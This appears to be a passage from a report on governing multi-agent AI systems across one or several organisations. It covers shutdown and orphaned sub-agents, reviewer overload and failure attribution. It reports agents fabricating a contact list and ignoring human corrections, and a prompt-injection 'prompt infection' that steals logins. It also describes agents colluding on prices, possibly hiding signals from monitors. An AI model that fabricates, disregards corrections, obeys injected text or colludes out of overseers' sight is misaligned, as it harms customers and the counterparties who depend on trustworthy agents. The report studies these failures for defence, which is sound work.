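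IMDA's framework, now in version 1.5, divides the agent supply chain more finely, into model developers, platform providers, tool providers, system providers that build applications, deployers and end users. Under the framework, one company can play several of these roles. A "platform" here is software on which others build agents, not a marketplace where agents meet. Organisations that deploy agents remain accountable for what the agents do. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, which describes the January 2026 version, says that compliance is voluntary but that these organisations are still legally accountable.

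IMDA recommends that contracts with outside parties allocate obligations on security, performance and data protection. It also recommends asking suppliers for a separate identity for each agent and logs of the tools it uses. These requests could help the deployer detect a problem and sometimes act on it. But a large supplier may refuse a small company. In that case, IMDA says the deployer should look for another product, build its own or give the agent less to do.

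A deployer can give an agent less to do without anyone else's consent. In one of IMDA's case studies, the pharmaceutical company MSD confines agents that come with a vendor's software to that vendor's own products by default. Each vendor will have tested its agents in its own environment, but nobody may have tested what happens when they act across several vendors' systems. The restriction is less convenient for MSD, but it rules out a type of failure that neither MSD nor any one vendor would be well placed to notice.

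The Australian Signals Directorate's advice on design is mainly for developers, its advice on development is for developers and vendors, and its advice on deployment and operation is for vendors and operators (roughly what this report calls deploying organisations). Some duties are clear whichever party carries them out. For example, the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, must decide when it needs human approval. The guidance also recommends having ways to interrupt a running task, roll back to an earlier version and limit the resources an agent can use.

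Because the guidance addresses both vendors and operators, each can read the advice to monitor live behaviour and assume that the other is doing it. The guidance recommends that organisations clearly assign responsibility for errors, but leaves them to decide how to divide it between themselves. The five questions can help, because each company answers separately whether it receives the alerts and what it would do if one arrived at two in the morning.

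Counterparties are harder to fit into any of these schemes. The retailer and the courier are both deployers, each accountable for its own agent, but the failure came from the courier's harmless-looking repetition combined with the retailer's reasonable rule. IMDA recognises that outcomes are harder to test for when agents cross organisational boundaries, especially when a company cannot inspect the other side's system, but its advice on outside parties is mainly about those that supply a deployer with models, agents or tools. The retailer could still follow that advice by adding a clause to the delivery contract requiring the courier to announce repeated reports. It cannot do this with a stranger's agent that arrives through the website.

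Some of the Australian Signals Directorate's recommendations, such as a single audit log of all exchanges between agents and a registry that excludes unknown agents, would help between companies. A company can set these up internally, but between the retailer and the courier, someone would have to decide who runs them, who pays for them and who may read them. The guidance does not cover these decisions.

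Guidance for individual deployers can still help with failures between them. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends checking the critical parts of an agent's output against several sources. If the refund agent had checked each report against the warehouse's own record of returned shoes, it would have found one pair for every two reports and stopped. The retailer could have added that check without the courier's agreement.

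But the courier could have prevented the loss most easily. It knew about the outage before the refund agent paid anyone twice, and one message to the retailer would have been enough. Neither the cloud model nor the two governments' guidance gives one deployer a general duty to warn another, so unless the delivery contract required a warning, the courier could have followed all three without sending one.

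## Failures when one organisation governs every agent

A company that runs every agent in a system doesn't need another company to warn it of a failure. It can read all the logs, switch off any agent and correct its own records, so a map based on authority alone would show "yes" for all three abilities. But the company may still miss a failure for days, stop one agent while others keep running, or not know what to repair.

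The fictional insurer's claims system shows how failures happen when one organisation governs every agent. The insurer owns all four agents in the chain (intake, triage, assessment and payment), and customers typed in their own claims before any of them used an AI browser.

### Errors that pass from agent to agent

Suppose the intake agent misreads a repair estimate of $480 as $4,800. The triage agent classifies the claim as large, the assessment agent finds that the policy covers it, and the payment agent pays. Reid and colleagues call this a cascading reliability failure, in which one agent makes an error and the next accepts it as valid input. The other three agents did their jobs correctly with what they received. The insurer will notice the error only if someone compares the payment with the estimate the customer uploaded.

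Cemri and colleagues studied such breakdowns in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that they sorted failures from more than 1,600 records of agents' runs into 14 types, and concludes from their work that poor coordination and poor system design do as much harm as errors by individual models. Reid and colleagues cite a study that attributes roughly one in three failures to miscoordination between agents, such as withholding information or guessing instead of asking. That figure is a share of failures and does not measure how often these systems fail.

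Errors at the start of a chain of agents seem to matter most. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Barrak in which one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

A fixed format for handoffs can catch some of these errors. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in a sentence that leaves out the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the handoff had used a form with a field for the departure airport, the booking agent would have found the field empty and asked.

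But $4,800 is a valid entry in an amount field. To catch the error, the insurer needs a check at the end of the chain that compares the payment with the customer's original documents. The insurer can test this check by feeding a wrong amount into one handoff and seeing whether the error reaches the payment agent.

### When agents agree on a wrong answer

The insurer could instead have several agents read each estimate and accept the figure they agree on. This works well if the agents make different mistakes. False consensus occurs when they settle on the same wrong answer, either because they share a weakness or because they influence each other.

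Different models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models from public leaderboards in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which Reid and colleagues cite. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if each had picked at random from three wrong options. Some of the excess may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, but matching errors are a problem for a company relying on the vote whatever their cause.

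Suppose two models each misread 20 of every 100 estimates, and the insurer accepts a figure only when they agree. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 4 estimates and agree on a wrong figure for 2.4 of them. They agree on the right figure for 64, so about one accepted figure in 28 is wrong. But blurry photographs are hard for both models. If that makes both wrong on 12 estimates, they agree on a wrong figure for about 7 and on the right one for 72, so one accepted figure in 11 is wrong. That is still better than the one in five that a single model gets wrong, but much worse than the insurer would expect if it assumed the mistakes were independent.

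Agents also influence each other when they can see each other's answers. Developers train language models to be agreeable to users, and in a group this can make an agent drop a correct answer because the others disagree. Reid and colleagues cite experiments in which Weng and colleagues found substantial conformity across a range of leading models. To reduce this influence, Reid and colleagues suggest hiding the other answers during the first round of a vote, changing the order in which agents speak, and adding an agent whose job is to dissent. These measures do not address a weakness that the agents share. For that, the insurer would need different models or evidence from outside the group. The same applies when a company uses one language model to grade the work of another.

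### Who could have stopped the search for the contact list

AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage, runs the AI Village experiment. In the experiment, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts that was supposed to help four of the agents organise an event. Claude Sonnet named its empty file "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", and the four agents then spent four days looking for the contents. According to Reid and colleagues, this took more than eight hours of each agent's time.

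People detected the failure long before it ended and repeatedly told the agents that the list did not exist. But the agents had a file that seemed to prove it did, and their stored memories contained the same claim. Claude Opus tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox. The agents could disregard the corrections because they were only chat messages.

As the operator, AI Digest could have ended the search sooner by pausing the agents, removing the file and clearing the false belief from their memories. Removing the file alone might not have been enough. A person eventually stepped in, and AI Digest later banned o3 after months of similar fabrications. AI Digest may have waited because the project exists to observe what agents do, but a business in the same position would have lost four days of work.

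Reid and colleagues suggest labelling each shared file with its creator and the evidence it is based on. The label would have shown that Claude Sonnet made this file itself, without a source. They also note that using models from different companies doesn't reliably prevent such a failure, because this group already included models from different companies.

### Reviewers who cannot keep up

AI Digest had people who noticed the problem, but a company whose agents make thousands of decisions a day usually relies on reviewers who approve requests from a queue. Oversight saturation occurs when agents produce more than those reviewers can properly check. Reviewers then tire and trust the agents too much, as IMDA warns, and over the years they may also lose the skill to judge the work. None of this triggers an alarm, because requests still get processed.

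Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer, with separate limits for different levels of risk. When the queue exceeds the limit, the company slows the agents down, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers. To find a sensible limit, it can track how long requests wait, how long reviewers take to respond, how often they refer a case upwards and how often they overrule an agent (the override rate).

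The override rate is hard to interpret alone because a low rate could mean that the agents make few mistakes or that reviewers aren't reading the requests. The company can help distinguish the two by seeding the queue with requests it knows are wrong and counting how many the reviewers reject. It also needs to stop a seeded request from taking effect if someone approves it.

Suppose the insurer seeds 40 errors on a normal day and another 40 on a day with twice as many requests. The table assumes real errors are as easy to spot as seeded ones, and reviewers never overrule a correct request.

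| | Normal day | Double load |
|---|---|---|
| Real requests | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Seeded errors caught, out of 40 | 30 (75%) | 16 (40%) |
| Real requests overruled | 15 | 16 |
| Override rate | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Estimated real errors | 20 | 40 |
| Estimated real errors approved | 5 | 24 |

The agents make errors at the same rate, but the reviewers approve nearly five times as many of them, so the override rate halves. A manager might misread this drop as a sign that the agents have improved. The insurer should set the load limit somewhere between the two volumes.

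The estimates are rough. Catching 30 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate between about 60% and 86%, so the insurer should repeat the test. Seeded errors may also be more obvious than real ones. Reid and colleagues suggest also including past cases for which someone with plenty of time has worked out the right answer. They recommend these measures but report no results from companies that have tried them.

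As well as spotting errors, reviewers need to be able to pause a workflow, withdraw an agent's access and reverse pending actions. Reid and colleagues also suggest giving reviewers a finished case and asking them to reconstruct what happened, why, and where someone could have intervened. Reviewers who can't do this without time pressure are unlikely to manage it during an incident.

### Agents that outlive the one that launched them

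Once the insurer has noticed a failure, it has to stop every agent involved, and it may not know how many there are. Suppose the assessment agent launches three sub-agents for each large claim, to examine photographs, look up parts prices and compare past claims. Each sub-agent can launch three more. An engineer who switches off the assessment agent might leave 12 others running, still calling paid services and writing to the claim file. Reid and colleagues call these leftover agents orphaned instances.

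In a recursive shutdown, the assessment agent receives the stop command and signals its sub-agents to stop, and they signal theirs. This depends on every agent in the chain still working. If the assessment agent crashes, it may never send the signal. A safer design would keep the list of running agents in separate software that can stop each one directly.

Expiry times provide a backstop. If every sub-agent shuts down after ten minutes unless something renews it, an orphan can run for ten minutes at most. In the exposure formula, this limits the time a stop takes to have full effect. A shorter expiry time reduces the possible loss but may interrupt genuine work. The insurer can also cap the number of sub-agents and the calls they make.

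### Requests that the sender had no right to make

Stopping an agent or withdrawing its permissions may also fail to contain the harm if the agent has already persuaded another agent to act. The insurer's intake agent has no permission to pay anyone, but it can send the payment agent a message such as "Claim approved, please release the funds." If the payment agent complies, money leaves the company. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, because the payment agent uses its authority on behalf of an agent that lacks it.

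The problem is older than language models, but Reid and colleagues consider agents especially prone to it because developers generally don't train models to question whether the sender of an instruction has the authority to give it. The weakness can also lie in a tool. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, list poorly built tools that fail to verify a user's identity or permissions before a privileged action. In another variant, an agent that lacks a permission launches a new agent that has it.

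One remedy is to narrow authority each time an agent delegates. Suppose a claims manager can read all claims and approve payments up to $10,000. She asks the assessment agent to settle one claim, and it receives authority for that claim only, up to $500. The assessment agent asks a sub-agent to check the photographs and gives it permission to read them but not to pay. If a photograph contains a hidden instruction to order a payment, the sub-agent has no payment authority to use or pass on.

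This works only if the payment agent checks each request before paying. Software outside the language model should confirm that the request traces back to someone with the right to approve it and that the approval is still valid. These checks do not stop an agent from misusing authority it has, so a $400 claim that the assessment agent wrongly approves will still pass.

### Finding out what to repair

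The insurer can recover one mistaken payment without knowing its cause, but it needs to know the cause to find the other claims that went wrong in the same way. If the intake agent misreads every estimate from one chain of garages, hundreds of customers may have received the wrong amount. If the triage agent changed the figure instead, the error affects a different set of claims.

Reid and colleagues distinguish three ways the search for a cause can fail. Records may be missing or scattered across agents. The records may be complete, but with the decisive step hard to identify among hundreds of others. Or no step may be decisive, because the harm came from a combination of reasonable actions.

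Several research groups have measured how well language models can trace a failure to its source. The 2025 Who&When dataset contains 184 failed runs, each labelled with the agent responsible and the step that decided the outcome. *AgenTracer* reports that leading reasoning models are generally less than 10% accurate at this task. Its own small model, trained for the purpose, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on the dataset by up to 18.18%.

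Part of the difficulty was that Who&When contains what each agent produced but not what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that in at least 21% of the cases, nobody could reliably find the cause from such records. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, with every input included, and asked models to find the agent and step responsible. They define the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a checking agent should have caught an earlier mistake and didn't, the checker's step is the decisive one.

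| What the model had to work with | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete record | 66% | 30% |
| Record without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Record without inputs or details of the system's design | 54% | 17% |
| Complete record, plus the ability to rerun parts of the system | 67% | 33% |
| Complete record, but not the correct answer to the task | 59% | 26% |

Better records help, and they need not be hard to collect. Chen and colleagues collected theirs with a layer of software between the agents and the language model, without changing the agents. But even with a complete record, the models named the wrong step about 70% of the time. The last row is probably closest to the insurer's position, since a company investigating a failure often doesn't know what the right result would have been. Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o did better than Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B.

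*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) disputes the conclusion that models are bad at identifying which step caused a failure. It argues that many failures have several defensible causes, so a test that accepts only one will mark reasonable answers as wrong. For the study, three experienced AI engineers independently examined 289 runs and marked every step they thought contributed to failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three engineers agreed on only 16.2%, and 56.1% were marked by just one. For example, one engineer might expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts that it starts by writing code.

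They then scored each model on how closely its ranking of suspicious steps matched the engineers' votes, where 1 is a perfect match. On short runs, which averaged 8 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79, compared with 0.31 for random guessing. On longer runs, which averaged 33 steps, it scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for random guessing. GPT-5.1 was close behind on the short runs but scored 0.37 on the long ones. Combining models from different companies improved the results.

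This is good evidence that the earlier tests were too harsh. It doesn't show that the insurer can find what to repair. A ranked list of suspects can help a developer improve the system, but someone correcting customers' payments has to decide which figure was wrong. Investigating each long run also took the engineers about 31 minutes, longer than the 20 minutes the shoe retailer had to cancel a refund. Someone looking for one error might be faster, since the engineers were annotating every step.

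Researchers can avoid arguments about what caused a failure by creating the failure themselves. In *Who&When Pro*, Liu and colleagues (2026) replayed successful runs up to a chosen point and then inserted an error. They kept a run only if the error made it fail, as *ReCast* (2026) explains, and collected 12,326 cases with a known cause. *DeFA* (2026) reports that some of these cases still have more than one acceptable answer. *CatchBench* (2026) also points out that the test begins with a run already known to have failed. It measures diagnosis, so a high score would not mean that a model could detect a failure as it happened.

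Finding the step that caused a failure is still harder than finding the agent responsible. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) found a marked gap between the two for every method it compared. Both Chen and colleagues and In and colleagues name only models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better with the same records.

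Some failures have no single decisive step for a model to find. Suppose the insurer's intake agent adds 10% to an estimate when a photograph is unclear, the triage agent adds 10% for hidden damage, and the assessment agent adds 10% for rising parts prices. Each allowance is sensible, but together they turn a $1,000 repair into a payment of $1,331. If the insurer can tolerate overpaying by 15%, removing any one allowance would not have prevented the failure, because the other two still add 21%. Under the rule that Chen and colleagues use, an investigator might blame the triage agent, because its allowance took the total past 15%. If another agent had acted second, the same rule would have led the investigator to blame that agent instead.

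The insurer can still repair this failure by recalculating the payments from the original estimates and letting only one agent add an allowance. Reid and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which person answers for the system as a whole, so that the repair can begin before anyone knows which agent caused the failure. Choosing that person is easier inside one company, because the company bears the loss whichever agent caused it.

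## Failures when several organisations share rules

When agents from several companies work under shared rules, one company's agent can cause a loss at another, and neither may be able to repair it alone. Suppose the bakery and the mill join a marketplace where 12 mills sell flour to 300 bakeries, all through agents. The bakery's reach still ends at its own agent, even though the mill has accepted the same rules.

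Reid and colleagues divide control over such a system into three layers. Each deploying organisation controls its own agents through their instructions, permissions and logs. The agreement can control the participants by defining terms, requiring joint tests and settling in advance who bears which losses. The infrastructure controls what passes between agents. For example, the ordering system can reject an incomplete message, check who sent it or suspend an account. In the flour marketplace, one company, the operator, writes the agreement and runs the infrastructure.

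A rule often needs all three layers to work. The marketplace's agreement might require mills to confirm each order within an hour. Only the mill can make its agent send the confirmation, and only the ordering system can cancel unconfirmed orders automatically. If the agreement didn't mention cancellation, a mill that had already loaded a truck could reasonably object.

### What stops at the boundary

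Two conditions reduce each company's reach when its agents deal with another company's. The first, which Reid and colleagues call cross-organisational opacity, is that a company cannot inspect the design, settings or current state of a counterparty's agent, and its logs and monitoring cover only its own side. The bakery can't tell whether the mill's agent runs on the same language model as its own and so has the same weaknesses.

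The other condition is cross-boundary irreversibility. Once an agent has made a binding commitment or sent data to another organisation, the agent's owner cannot reverse that alone. The mill may already have ground the flour and hired a haulier. The bakery then has to rely on the mill's goodwill, a dispute clause or a court, all of which are much slower than the agents. This makes a purchase under an outdated spending limit hard to undo, unless the marketplace holds orders for a clearance period before they become final.

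Opacity mainly limits who can detect a failure, and irreversibility limits who can remediate it. Containment is less affected because each company can still stop its own agent. However, stopping only one agent may not be enough.

### Misread fields and spreading instructions

Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents restate the terms before they commit, to catch a mismatch like the one over "deadline" in the flour order. This would help only if the agents avoided the word they understood differently. Two messages confirming "deadline Friday" would match, but "in the bakery's storeroom by 6 a.m. on Friday" would have revealed the problem.

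Once somebody has detected this failure, either company can contain it by pausing its orders. The marketplace operator can detect it by noticing that bakeries keep reporting late deliveries that mills have recorded as on time. It can also define the field for everyone, which no single mill or bakery could do. The two companies are responsible for fixing the resulting problems, and the agreement determines whose interpretation applies. Reid and colleagues add that an attacker could exploit such differences deliberately, a risk that the security organisation OWASP includes in its guidance on agents.

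Malicious instructions can also spread through ordinary business messages by making each agent that reads them pass them on. Reid and colleagues cite Lee and Tiwari (2024), who call this prompt infection. In the flour marketplace, an attacker could hide text in a product listing that tells buyers' agents to reveal their login details and copy the text into their next order. Each company would see only a small oddity, such as a strange note on an order.

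The operator could spot the same text in hundreds of messages, at least until an infected agent started rewording it. According to Reid and colleagues, Riegler and Gautam counted 506 attempts to inject instructions in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. Sixty were duplicate posts from one source, which an operator can find easily. The figure is for attempts, so it doesn't show how many agents obeyed.

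Each company can protect its own agent without waiting for the others. For example, it can use an agent with no permissions to rephrase incoming text before a more powerful agent reads it. The operator can remove the listing and suspend the seller. But nobody can clean the memory of another company's agent, and one bakery that doesn't clean its own agent's memory could infect the rest again. Only the bakery whose login details leaked can change them on the other services where it used them.

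### Records that don't join and data that loses its conditions

Suppose a bakery receives rye flour instead of wheat. The bakery, marketplace, mill and haulier may all have complete logs, but each uses its own order numbers. An investigator could try to match the entries by time, but if the marketplace handles 200 orders an hour and the mill's clock is three minutes slow, about ten orders could be the right one. Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain.

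Companies usually discover the missing link between their records when they investigate another failure, and by then nobody can restore it with certainty. They can sometimes reconstruct it if all four companies disclose their records, but any of them can refuse. The operator could prevent the problem by giving each order an identifier that every participant must record. Signed logs would also stop a company from secretly changing its entries later, though a signature doesn't prove that an entry was true.

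The gap also makes the cause harder to find. An investigator with only one company's logs may not know what the other company's agent received, and the experiments by Chen and colleagues showed how much those inputs matter.

Limits on how data may be used can also be lost when the data crosses the same boundary. A customer gives the bakery her address, mentions a nut allergy, and agrees that the bakery may use both only for her wedding cake. The bakery's agent asks the haulier's agent for a clean van and explains that the customer has a nut allergy. The haulier now has her medical information but doesn't know that she limited its use. Reid and colleagues note that agents often disclose private facts while justifying a request, even if they have been told to withhold them.

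The bakery can detect the leak if it checks outgoing messages, and it can stop further leaks. The haulier probably can't detect the leak, because it doesn't know what the customer agreed to. But only the haulier can stop using the information or delete it, and the bakery can't verify that it has done so. The customer can neither detect the leak nor stop it. Preventing the leak therefore matters more here than responding quickly. The bakery's agent could work with a placeholder such as "customer 12", while separate software inserts only the address into the message to the haulier.

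### When the company that can act profits from the failure

The bakery and the haulier would both prefer not to leak medical information, whereas the companies with the most control over the agents profit from algorithmic collusion. Reid and colleagues use the term for agents that break the shared rules by finding a way to coordinate while running. Many economists use it for any case in which learning algorithms produce prices above the competitive level without anyone having designed them to, even if no one has broken a rule.

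Agents can collude openly. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes simulated auctions in which agents were told to maximise profit and could use a chat channel. Models from every major developer used the channel to form cartels, and one agent proposed, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle". An operator can catch this by reading the messages. Agents might also hide signals in the wording of a message or the timing of a bid, which is much harder to catch. In tacit collusion, they exchange no messages and respond only to each other's prices.

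Tacit collusion depends on how quickly rivals respond to a price cut. Suppose two mills each earn $100 a day at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns $180 a day until its rival matches the cut, and then each earns $60. If the rival takes a day to respond, the first mill gains $80, then loses $40 a day relative to the high price, so the gain is gone after two more days. If the rival's agent responds within an hour, the gain is only about $3.30 and is gone after two more hours. An agent that planned just one day ahead would therefore cut its price against the slow rival but keep it high against the fast one.

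### Evidence from German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market concerns petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that stations that adopted the software increased their margins only if they had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. This suggests that the software weakened competition, because better demand forecasting alone should have helped stations without competitors too.

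In a shorter article, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, team members Clark and Ershov (2023) explain that outsiders could not see which stations used the software, so the team inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour. They looked at how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to crude oil prices and local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed sharply within four weeks. About 20% of stations met the test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

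Stations that choose new software may differ from the rest in other ways that affect profit, so the team predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. Clark and Ershov estimate that adoption raised margins by roughly 15% overall. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% where every station adopted, compared with markets where none did. Reid and colleagues give roughly 36% for these small markets but omit the condition that every station had to adopt.

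These figures are for margins, not pump prices. If a station makes 10 cents on a litre, a 40% rise in its margin adds 4 cents to the price, or €2 on a 50-litre tank. Few drivers would notice the increase, and even fewer could trace it to software.

After adopting pricing software, stations in markets where every station adopted it became quicker to match a rival's price cut but no more likely to follow a price rise. This fits a strategy of punishing price cuts, though it also resembles an ordinary promise to match a competitor's price. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the software companies or petrol brands. They also could not tell whether rival stations used the same software, which matters because a common supplier could coordinate its customers' prices, or stop doing so, more easily than any station could. Harrington (2024) writes that stations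 in Germany widely adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems.

### Experiments with language-model agents

The petrol software was not based on language models. Earlier simulations used Q-learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error which action brings the highest reward in each situation. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* reports that such algorithms learned to keep prices high without communicating, by punishing price cuts for a while and then returning to cooperation. Sceptics replied that the algorithms needed too much costly training for companies to use them this way.

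Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents compete in a simulated market for 300 rounds. They told each agent to maximise long-term profit, without suggesting that it cooperate or mentioning that its rival was a machine. Each agent saw every seller's past prices but only its own sales and profit. The agents quickly reached prices well above the competitive level.

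Small changes to the instructions made a large difference. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, and another pointed out that a lower price could increase sales. Prices were too high under both, but the first version brought profits close to those of a monopolist. A marketplace operator reviewing either version would have found nothing that looked like an order to collude.

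To find out why the agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues rewound some runs and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices, which is good evidence that concern about price wars contributed to the high prices. The main findings also held when they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a newer model.

The main objection is that real competitors differ more than two copies of one agent do. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. "Patient" agents were told to value future profit, while "short-sighted" ones focused on immediate profit.

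| Sellers in the simulated market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less access to rivals' past prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one running on a smaller model | 21% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning algorithm that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
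| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between sellers weakened the effect, but a difference in model size hardly changed it. The larger model tended to set the price and the smaller one to follow. Prices were highest with three sellers, and the effect almost disappeared with five. This matters for other research because, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out, most studies of algorithmic collusion cover markets with only two sellers.

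How a company connects a language model to its pricing system can matter as much as which model it uses. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated sellers of identical goods, where buyers always choose the cheapest. Theory predicts prices close to cost in such a market, and most conventional learning algorithms eventually reached them, but language-model agents that saw the raw history of rivals' prices and set one price each round could keep prices high.

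Other agents in the same study received a summary of their own past profits and periodically produced a range of prices with a probability for each. When two of these agents competed, prices moved towards the competitive level. When agents of the two different designs competed, one could keep its price high while the other repeatedly undercut it slightly, which left both prices above cost. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who checks only the model and its instructions may miss the cause of high prices. They avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

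None of these simulations includes a new mill entering the market because prices are high, or a large buyer threatening to leave. Keppo and colleagues acknowledge that language-model pricing is too recent for large-scale data from real markets. The petrol study has real customers, but it covers older software and a market where the product is nearly uniform and stations can see each other's published prices. Together, the two kinds of evidence justify monitoring a marketplace with a few sellers and similar goods, but neither measures how much language-model agents have raised prices anywhere.

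### Who could stop the mills

If three of the 12 mills supply most of the bakeries in one region, and their agents settle on a high price, each of the three can change its own agent's instructions or withdraw the agent. Keppo and colleagues found that agents respond to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. But a mill that gives such an instruction loses profit if its rivals don't do the same.

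A mill may not notice a problem, because its own sales look healthy. It could read its agent's reasoning logs, but Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models in *Faithful yet Collusive* and concluded that this isn't enough on its own. The model whose written reasoning best matched the structure of its decisions still kept prices above the competitive level. Reid and colleagues also warn against training an agent to avoid suspicious statements, because this could teach it to coordinate less visibly.

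The agreement can require every mill to apply the same controls, so that no mill loses out by adopting them alone. The operator can also suspend agents whose prices move together, though it may hesitate if it earns commission on their sales. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso on platforms and sellers that learn, without any agreement between them, to exploit the biases of customers' shopping agents. A map of the flour marketplace should therefore not assume that the operator is neutral.

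The bakeries can buy from a mill outside the group if one has spare flour. A competition authority can demand records and order changes, but Clark and Ershov note that most countries' laws target communication between competitors, which tacit collusion doesn't involve.

Remediation is the hardest of the three. To repay the bakeries, someone has to estimate what flour would have cost if the mills had competed, and nobody observed that price. A bakery that paid $550 a tonne overpaid by $50 if the competitive price was $500, but by only $20 if it was $530. The mills would argue for the smaller overpayment, and they hold most of the cost records that could settle the question.

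### Using up a shared resource

Together, agents can also harm their owners even when each agent does what its owner wants. Suppose five companies fish the same lake, and each has an agent that decides how much to catch. The lake holds 100 tonnes of fish at the start of the season, and whatever remains at the end doubles before the next season, up to 100 tonnes. The companies can therefore catch a total of 50 tonnes every season, or 10 tonnes each, indefinitely.

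If each agent takes 12 tonnes instead, 40 tonnes remain and grow to 80. After the next season 20 remain and grow to 40, and in the third season the companies catch the last fish. One company could prevent this by cutting its catch to 2 tonnes if the others kept taking 12. But if the other four responded by taking 13 each, the lake would still be empty after the fourth season, and the company that cut back would have caught the least.

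GovSim, a 2024 test by Piatti and colleagues, put groups of language-model agents in similar situations involving a fishery, a pasture and a pollution problem. Reid and colleagues report that most of the groups quickly used up the resource, although a sustainable strategy was available. The agents had neutral instructions, and the models are now old. The result shows that the failure can happen, but not how often current agents would cause it. Ren and colleagues later proposed reputation systems to keep such groups cooperating. Reid and colleagues cite this work for a weakness in that remedy: language models give praise too much weight when they combine reports about other agents.

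Each fishing company knows its own catch but needs someone to measure the lake's fish stock and add up all the catches. If the companies share a licensing body, that body can detect a decline in the stock and contain it with enforceable quotas. A company acting alone can only limit its own catch and hope the others do the same. Reid and colleagues cite the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who found that communities can sustain shared resources through monitoring, quotas and penalties that increase with each offence. Remediation may be impossible for anyone once no fish remain to breed.

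### When everyone reacts to the same signal

A marketplace can also fail because too many agents make the same sensible choice at once. In the flour marketplace, each of the 300 bakeries buys one tonne a day, so the 12 mills sell an average of 25 tonnes each. Suppose each mill can grind up to 60 tonnes a day. One mill cuts its price slightly overnight, and in the morning all 300 agents order from it. It can't fill 240 of the orders, while the other 11 mills have no customers. The mill raises its price, and the following morning all the agents move to whichever mill is now cheapest.

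Reid and colleagues call these destabilising dynamics. They cite the 2010 Flash Crash, when US shares temporarily lost about $1 trillion in value and automated trading contributed to the fall, but they give no real case involving language-model agents. Although flour agents are much slower than share-trading algorithms, they could still cause trouble if most of them came from a few suppliers and checked prices at the same hour.

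The mill can contain part of the problem by refusing orders beyond its capacity, but it can't tell whether the rise in demand is temporary or lasting. A bakery sees only that its order failed. The operator can see all the orders move at once and can pause switching, as a stock exchange's circuit breaker pauses trading. It could also have each agent check prices every ten days, with the checks staggered across bakeries. About 28 bakeries would then switch on the first day, and the mill would sell about 53 tonnes and could adjust its price before the next group checked. After a failure, the operator can let bakeries reorder, but it can't recover the bread they were unable to bake that morning.

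### What only the operator can see

Two companies can find a misread field by comparing their records, but no two participants could recognise collusion among several mills, the decline of a shared stock or a rush by hundreds of buyers from their own records. An infection that changes its wording may also look like unrelated incidents until someone collects reports from many companies. Reid and colleagues call this a population-scale monitoring gap. The operator is well placed to close the gap because it runs the shared system, but it needs data that orders don't contain.

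| Failure | Pattern across participants | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading instructions | Similar odd actions at several companies within hours | Message contents and prompt incident reports |
| Collusion | Prices that rise together and stay high when costs fall | Price changes with exact times, sellers' costs, and the pricing software each seller uses |
| Depletion | Total use that exceeds what the resource can replace | Every participant's use and an independent measure of the stock |
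| Correlated reactions | Many buyers making the same switch at once | Orders and cancellations as they happen, and which agents share a supplier |

Without cost data, the operator could easily mistake a rise in the price of wheat for collusion, because all the mills would raise their prices together, and it would then suspend honest sellers. It could learn more from a joint test in which it lowers one agent's price and watches how the others respond, but only if the mills enter the same agents they use for real sales.

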